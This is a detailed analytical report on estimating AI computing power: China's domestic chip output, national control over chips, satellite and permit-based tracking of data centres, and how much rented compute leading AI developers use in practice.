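Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's domestic production, so the accuracy of such an estimate depends mostly on the figure for Huawei. Alibaba's chip business is second, with 70,500.

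Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals.

SemiAnalysis seems at first to be much more optimistic about Chinese chip production. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC, the Chinese company that fabricates Huawei's chips, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. They wrote that SMIC could make tens of millions of silicon dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascends. They thought Huawei could finish over 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

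But that figure assumes that Huawei can get as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it wants. With only Chinese HBM, the same analysts expected 250,000 to 300,000 chips, far fewer than Epoch AI does. The two organisations agree that memory is the bottleneck. They differ over which memory Huawei can use:

| Memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Patel and colleagues' view in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
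| Chinese HBM | 240,000 chips | 250,000 to 300,000 chips |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 chips | Stockpile gone by the end of 2025, smuggling uncertain |
| Slower memory of other types | 750,000 chips | Unsuitable for leading models |

Half of Epoch AI's total thus consists of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which was not yet in mass production when Patel and colleagues wrote. The chip uses slower memory and is meant for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input. Readers who doubt its usefulness would have reason to reduce the 880,000 substantially.

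The close match on Chinese HBM is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT, China's main memory maker. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) puts CXMT at about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches these rates only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

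Even so, Huawei's output would remain far below Nvidia's if these estimates were off by a large margin. Without the two timing assumptions, Huawei would make about 700,000 more chips, each with about half an H100's computing power, which would raise its output to between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make five million 910Cs if its memory supply were unlimited. Those chips would equal about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output.

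Huawei's own statements are consistent with a shortage. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in September the company moved the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

Huawei's chips may also perform below their specifications. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as more developers use it, but an estimate in H100e would not reflect that improvement or any shortfall in performance.

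Estimates of China's stock will probably become less certain. Outsiders know most about legal imports, because foreign vendors publish accounts, but Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company's market share in China has dropped to zero. Unless pending orders go through, growth in China's stock will come mainly from domestic production and smuggling, for which estimates have much wider ranges. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Anyone who could see wafers entering SMIC's production lines would therefore have more warning of new chips than they would at TSMC.

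Epoch AI's figures for legal imports, domestic production and smuggling imply that China has between about 7% and 14% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, depending on where smuggling falls within Epoch's interval. China is a distant second to the US at either end of that range. These estimates are enough to establish China's rank, but a government that wants to know whether its export controls are working needs a much more precise estimate of smuggling.

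### Chips on a country's soil and chips under its control

A chip's location is only one way to assign it to a country. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the wider AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. They add that neither having the headquarters nor hosting the activity is enough to give a government control.

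Two of Epoch AI's figures are easy to confuse. The 72% in AI Chip Imports is compute located in the United States, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a different dataset, which sorts chips by owner. In that dataset, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

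The company that runs a data centre also matters, because governments can give orders to companies based in their own country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the US, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. The study could confirm domestic operators for 11% of all investment, although many of the governments involved had promoted local data centres to gain independence from foreign powers.

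Richardson and colleagues went on to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some legal authority over. They started with an outside estimate that 54% of data centre capacity is in the US, then added the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

The 54% covers data centres in general, so Epoch AI's 72% is a better starting point for AI chips. Richardson and colleagues had little data on China, where American operators are rare, so it seems safer to apply their 48% only to the 18% of compute outside the United States and China. That gives 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48, or about 81%.

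This figure is rough because the team finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, when many of the projects were still plans, and used investment as a substitute for computing power. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. American companies had about 75% of the rest, and using that share instead would raise the total to about 85%.

A legal claim is also much weaker than possession. The host country, the operator's home country and the customers' home country may all claim authority over the same machines, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the US would often have to negotiate with the host. Chinese companies operated only 5% of the investment in the dataset, which probably understates their role. But ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that they rent more than a third of their compute from data centres abroad.

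## Watching data centres from satellites and permits

Customs records can show which country a chip is in, but not which building. Epoch AI's AI Data Centers dataset covers individual sites. At the latest count, it included 99, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. For each site, Epoch AI estimates when construction began, how much power the computers can draw and how many chips that power could run. It can make these estimates without the owner's help, but they are much better when the owner publishes information.

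### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers usually start from news reports, company announcements, social media or other people's databases. These often give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, the researchers found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

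From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by the equipment outside. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building and may have visible exhaust stacks. A data centre normally also has a substation, which looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables in the United States but often has a building over it in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

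Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, clouds permitting. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is enough to show when land was cleared and when a building went up. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs paid images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists puts their price at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Watching a known site is therefore cheap, but imaging all of Texas once would cost more than $10 million even at the lowest price, which is one reason to start the search with news reports.

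Permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre in the US normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments put the documents online. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' total capacity is a fair guide to the site's peak power demand. Full backup is becoming less common at the largest sites, so Epoch AI checks the figure against other evidence. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

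A permit records what a company may build, which isn't always what it builds. At the Colossus data centre in Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An estimate of the site's own generating capacity based on the permit would have been less than half the actual figure. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints from the public, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

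### From cooling units to chips

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre can't run more of them than it can cool. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is a short formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

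The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. News reports often don't specify whether a figure is for IT power or facility power. For example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1,200 megawatts of facility power.

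A second formula turns IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead factor)

This overhead factor covers the other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors and memory, and the remaining IT equipment. For most servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses 1.74, which it derived from the specifications of an Nvidia system. Take a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,200 watts:

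100,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

If those are Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, the site has about 120,000 H100e.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data centre. When the owner hasn't disclosed them, Epoch AI uses its own ownership dataset to look at which chips the company was acquiring one quarter earlier. Guessing the wrong generation of chip could cause a larger error than miscounting the fans. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the first three buildings at that site 79 megawatts of IT power each, but about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100e. The third building has nearly three times the computing power of the first because it opened two years later, when Google had better chips.

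### How accurate the estimates are

The Omaha site also provides the clearest test of the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the standard industry conversion, so the model was off by less than 1%.

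This comparison tests only the cooling capacity, so the close match doesn't show that Epoch AI's final figure for IT power is right. With any ordinary overhead, 210 megawatts of cooling would imply at least 175 megawatts of IT power, more than twice the 79 megawatts that Epoch AI lists for each building. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, and Epoch AI presumably had other evidence for the lower figure.

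Abilene is a better test of the final number, because more people have published figures for it. Epoch AI found six figures for the facility power of each building, some reported directly and some from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes an Oracle executive who later told investors, in September 2026, that six buildings with 618 megawatts had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 megawatts of IT power per building, the same figure that the site's builder, Crusoe, had given earlier. It is also consistent with the estimate of 147 megawatts, since the ratio of facility power to IT power is then 1.43.

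Crusoe said that each building would hold 50,000 Blackwell chips, which works out at 2,060 watts of IT power per chip. The worked example above used 1,200 × 1.74, or 2,088 watts. The close match is encouraging but unsurprising, because the factor of 1.74 comes from the specifications of the same kind of server.

Satellite-based estimates for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, can be compared with a stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the site's first cluster to a statement in SpaceX's filing of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power". A satellite image had shown 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. By June 2026, the estimates of IT power were about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment, about 900 based on the gas turbines and 946 based on the filing.

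Across the dataset, about 80% of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. The model is probably less accurate than those results suggest, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it.

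Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the original result. The researchers noticed the error because the result was absurd, but they might not have noticed an estimate that was 50% too high.

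Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because they don't reveal the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists' report, whose author had also worked on Epoch AI's images, concedes that the chips can't be seen but defends using images for broad estimates of capacity. The evidence from Abilene and Colossus 2 supports using them to estimate power. But Heim and Pilz are still right about chip type, which matters as much as power in an estimate of computing power.

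### How much of the world the dataset covers

Pilz and Heim also worked on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the main earlier attempt to list the world's large AI systems. The paper used web searches, company announcements and existing lists to compile a dataset of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Owners that announced little hardly appeared, and Google's TPUs were a particular gap. Coverage was better for the 25 largest known training runs, with about half of the systems behind them included.

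The satellite dataset started with similar coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced it in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the US, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

That interval is very wide for a basic question like how much is missing. Epoch AI calculates the percentage by comparing its sites with its estimate of all the chips sold, so errors in either affect the result. For example, if the sales estimate is too high, true coverage is higher than the calculated percentage.

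Epoch AI deliberately excludes some of the missing compute. It concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the US. It includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely.

An incomplete list can still give roughly the right proportions. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%, close to the 72% and 10% that Epoch AI later derived from trade records. The satellite dataset would be a poor basis for the same comparison, at least for China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart drawn from that dataset, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

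### From cleared land to running chips

The table shows how long five sites took from the first clearing of land until Epoch AI judged that the first building or cluster was running. The dates come from Epoch AI's page on each site, including *Huawei Horinger* for the one in China.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Months | IT power at first operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW |
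| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 | 42 MW |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 | 79 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 369 MW |

Colossus 2 was so quick partly because the company started with an existing building. Its eight months are also well below the minimum of about a year given earlier, but that range, one to 3.6 years, is how long a site needs to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power, according to Epoch AI's launch article. The first chips can be running much sooner. If training takes three months, a model could follow about 11 months after the first visible work on a site like Colossus 2, rather than 15.

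Most of these dates are estimates. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then. High-resolution images arrive irregularly, and companies disagree about what "operational" means.

Abilene shows how this can go wrong. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four of the eight buildings there as operating. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational at the site, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the start of the other two to late May. Those two had looked finished from above since March, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. The published capacity was double the real capacity for about a month.

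Forecasts of when data centres will be ready have tended to be too optimistic. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater to open in March 2026, and it opened in April. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. On Epoch AI's current timelines, they reached it in about June and November, each about four months late. Errors of this size are tolerable for a government that wants a year's warning.

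Company announcements can be much further off. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, said that its site in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in a satellite image taken 18 days earlier. It judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August, by which time Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A few satellite images would have been enough to discount the original date.

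Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024, with 100,000 H100e. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 in June 2025. Colossus 2 passed a million in mid-2026 and now has about 1.5 million.

The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site's computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year and its electrical power 2.3-fold, so each watt does about 1.4 times as much computing each year. Pilz and colleagues found a similar improvement of 1.34 times a year for 2019 to 2025. Grid operators should plan with the growth rate for electrical power, while the rate for computing power is more relevant to the size of future training runs. Computing power at the largest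 site is also growing faster than chip sales, which grow 2.5-fold a year, so the few largest sites are becoming more important. This helps anyone who can watch only a few sites.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI made its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, without permit documents like those available for many American sites. It relied mainly on images, the cooling model, company statements and what it knew about Huawei's chips.

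Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Buildings in two of the zones later got enough cooling for AI work, but those in the third did not, and Epoch AI doesn't count them. To decide whether a building was running, the researchers checked satellite images for coloured fringes on the cooling fans. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so spinning blades leave these fringes. The first building's fans had them in June 2025.

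In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of that building's cooling towers. There was none above the towers of a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August. Epoch AI used these observations to estimate 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100e.

Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 when Epoch AI published the comparison in November 2026. The figure is now about 5.5% because Colossus 2 has grown. Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's electrical power, but its chips provide less computing capacity per megawatt. It gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, whereas Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips, gets about 1,240. Judging the Chinese site by its size or cooling would therefore greatly overstate its computing capacity.

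Some of the inputs came from documents. Epoch AI assumed that only about 76% of the rack space was in use, based on a report about the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects the next building to open in late December 2026, based on a local government notice about its completion and an extra three months to install the servers.

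Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It has 123,000 H100e, about 8% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and 221 megawatts of power. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips there. The dataset includes so few Chinese sites that there could well be larger ones, so the comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 isn't a safe measure of China's largest site.

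### What the images miss

Small sites are hard to find, and they can matter individually as well as in total. The 100-megawatt site in the worked example would only just qualify for the dataset, yet its 48,000 B200s could perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 in about a day at peak speed, or several days in practice. A state or company could therefore train a model of that size in a building too small for Epoch AI to look for.

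Some large data centres have little visible equipment on the outside. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but an owner who wanted to hide a site might accept the extra cost.

Plans also change after construction has started. Images from May 2026 show that Microsoft had replaced the original layout of part of the Fairwater site with a design for nine new buildings. Epoch AI had expected the whole site to be running by September 2027 and now expects May 2028. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene but decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project. An observer who had followed the construction there would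 have identified the building correctly but attributed it to the wrong company.

The same problem affects sites that are already running, since tenants can change without any building work. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and no image would have revealed the deal. Capacity also overstates use, because data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their maximum power on average, according to Epoch AI. A training run can also be larger than any single site could support, because companies may increasingly spread one run over several locations, as Pilz and colleagues point out.

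## Working out which developer uses rented compute

A government that wants to know what a developer could build has to find out which computers the developer uses, and these often belong to someone else.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute an AI developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and the AI labs at Google and Meta use only part of what their companies own. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both companies also run recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts that people see, and Google rents chips to outside customers. OpenAI may have had more compute available than Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, even though a table of owners would put Google far ahead and leave OpenAI out.

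### Owner, operator, seller and tenant

Four companies can have a claim to the same chip. The chip owner bought it. The site operator provides the building, power and cooling. The cloud seller signs a contract with the tenant, the customer whose software runs on the chip.

At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Crusoe built the data centre and provides the buildings. Oracle installs and owns the Nvidia chips in them and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. Because Oracle generally leases its data centres, the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment, Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset lists such chips under Oracle, and its AI Chip Users dataset lists them under OpenAI. Both are correct, but adding Oracle's total to OpenAI's would count the same chips twice.

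Anthropic deals with only one company when it rents capacity at Colossus 1, because SpaceX both owns the chips and runs the site. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers, which adds a second seller. Ownership can also be shared, as at Meta's Hyperion site, which outside investors will partly own. Epoch AI informally assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, and advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets.

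### Assigning chips to owners

The owners dataset divides Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales by owner. Some chips are easy to assign. Google's TPUs go to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's Ascends to Chinese customers. The estimate for SpaceXAI is based on the Colossus sites.

It is harder to tell who buys Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through server makers. For most of 2025, it said that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data centre revenue, but it didn't give each company's share. Epoch AI therefore uses estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. Their average for Microsoft is about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data centre revenue was 19 ÷ 0.88, or just over 21%.

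Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. The analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, which is implausible for a company expanding so fast in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. Its other estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

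The analysts' figures are the weakest part of this. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and Nvidia sold almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in the year before. They can also conflict with what companies say. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000. Either Omdia's estimate was a third too low or Meta bought fewer chips than it planned, and Meta never confirmed which.

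These errors credit one American company with another's chips, so they hardly affect the finding that five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI compute. They matter more for comparisons between individual companies, such as Amazon and Meta.

### OpenAI's 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts

Epoch AI needs different evidence for each developer to work out who uses computing power from data on who owns it. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses. The table shows Epoch AI's conversion of those figures into computing power, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

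| End of year | Power disclosed | Compute, H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Electrical power roughly tripled each year, but computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI mostly rents on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling about three months earlier.

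An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and other IT equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts per chip. A megawatt therefore runs 688 H100s. By the same calculation, Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, needs 2,090 watts, but each one counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt provides about 1,210 H100e. In 2025 OpenAI added 1,300 megawatts and, on these estimates, 1.36 million H100e. That is about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, so most of the new power must have gone to Blackwells.

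OpenAI's figures appear to be rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. Rounding makes little difference to the 1.9 GW figure but a lot to the 0.2 GW figure, which could be from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Power could have grown 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold in 2024, and 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold in 2025. The claim that OpenAI triples its power every year is therefore much better supported for 2025 than for 2024.

Epoch AI thinks the gigawatts measure IT power, but gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other overheads. In that case, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

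Spending provides a separate check on the estimates from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Using rental prices, Epoch AI converts this spending to 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI has to work out the rate of spending on the last day of the year from annual totals, which is difficult when spending more than doubles in a year.

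These figures probably all exclude the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. It seems reasonable to leave them out when estimating what OpenAI could train, because OpenAI probably can't move those machines to research. A government interested in how widely people use OpenAI's models would want to include them.

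### The other four developers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers five American developers and acknowledges some guesswork. The table gives the estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and an assumed share |
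| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Site analysis and SpaceX's filings |

For SpaceXAI, the table uses the figure in Epoch AI's documentation. The launch article gave 615,000.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and estimates an average of 865 H100e per megawatt for the whole fleet.

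Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI. Scaling OpenAI's compute by the same percentage gives around 730,000 H100e for Anthropic, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi that probably serves it had another 200,000. Anthropic also rented from Google and used other Amazon chips, so 730,000 looks too low. Spending may understate Anthropic's compute because its chips were cheaper than OpenAI's or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

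For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief had said that around half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business. That half includes DeepMind's Gemini models when businesses use them, so Epoch AI credits DeepMind with 35% of it, and with 57% of the half that Google uses internally:

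3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

Only the 50–50 split comes from Google. Epoch AI chose the other two percentages after looking at indirect evidence, such as the $16.8 billion that Google's parent company spent in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research. DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

The estimate for Meta's lab has the same weakness. Analysts thought roughly half of Meta's chips went to recommendation systems, but Meta doesn't publish the split. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at the two Colossus sites, whose sizes SpaceX has disclosed.

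### Which rankings hold

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to tell which had more compute. SpaceXAI's interval lies entirely below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, so SpaceXAI almost certainly had less compute than all three. It probably had less than Meta's lab as well.

The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, so that comparison is less obvious. If the errors in the estimates were independent, a rough calculation from the intervals would give a 92% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, a 95% chance that it had more than Meta's lab, and only a 61% chance that it had more than DeepMind.

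Treating the errors in the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic as independent probably overstates the uncertainty about which company had more compute. If Nvidia's servers draw more power than Epoch AI thinks, both estimates are too high, but the companies' order stays the same. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, which seems right for that date.

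The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running AI compute if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five probably used less than half. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, to companies that run freely downloadable models, and to other kinds of AI such as recommendation systems and video generators.

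World chip sales are a loose guide to how much compute frontier developers have, because those developers can grow faster than the total. OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after about two and a half years. Eventually they would have no more compute to take over from others, and would grow only as fast as the industry could make chips. Chip sales would then be a better guide to frontier compute.

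All these estimates are for a single date, and the order may have changed since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at about threefold a year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, so Anthropic's annual rate of almost $40 billion is far closer to OpenAI's than it was in 2025. The dataset also leaves out Chinese developers, so a government can't use it to check whether one of them belongs in the top five.

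### What contracts reveal

Newer estimates will have to rely partly on contracts, which are public more often now that SpaceX and Anthropic are listed companies. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave one total for Anthropic's deals in September 2026. By November, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience, Anthropic's amended filing listed about $895 billion of commitments, the largest with Google, SpaceX and Amazon.

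Only $70 billion of that falls due in the next twelve months, and some of the capacity may never exist. Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease. Up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing not yet found.

Even when a contract is firm, it can be hard to work out from the payment how many chips it covers. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100e. That is around $4.50 per H100e an hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long-term rentals in August 2025. An analyst who knew only the monthly payment and used the middle of the 2025 range would have concluded that Google was renting about 870,000 H100e, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate.

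A seller's accounts can show how much of a deal has started. Meta signed a contract with the cloud company CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue and reported two customers that each accounted for more than 10% of it, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta accounted for no more than 10%, which means it was paying at most about $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year. Epoch AI inferred that no more than about a third of the deal was running.

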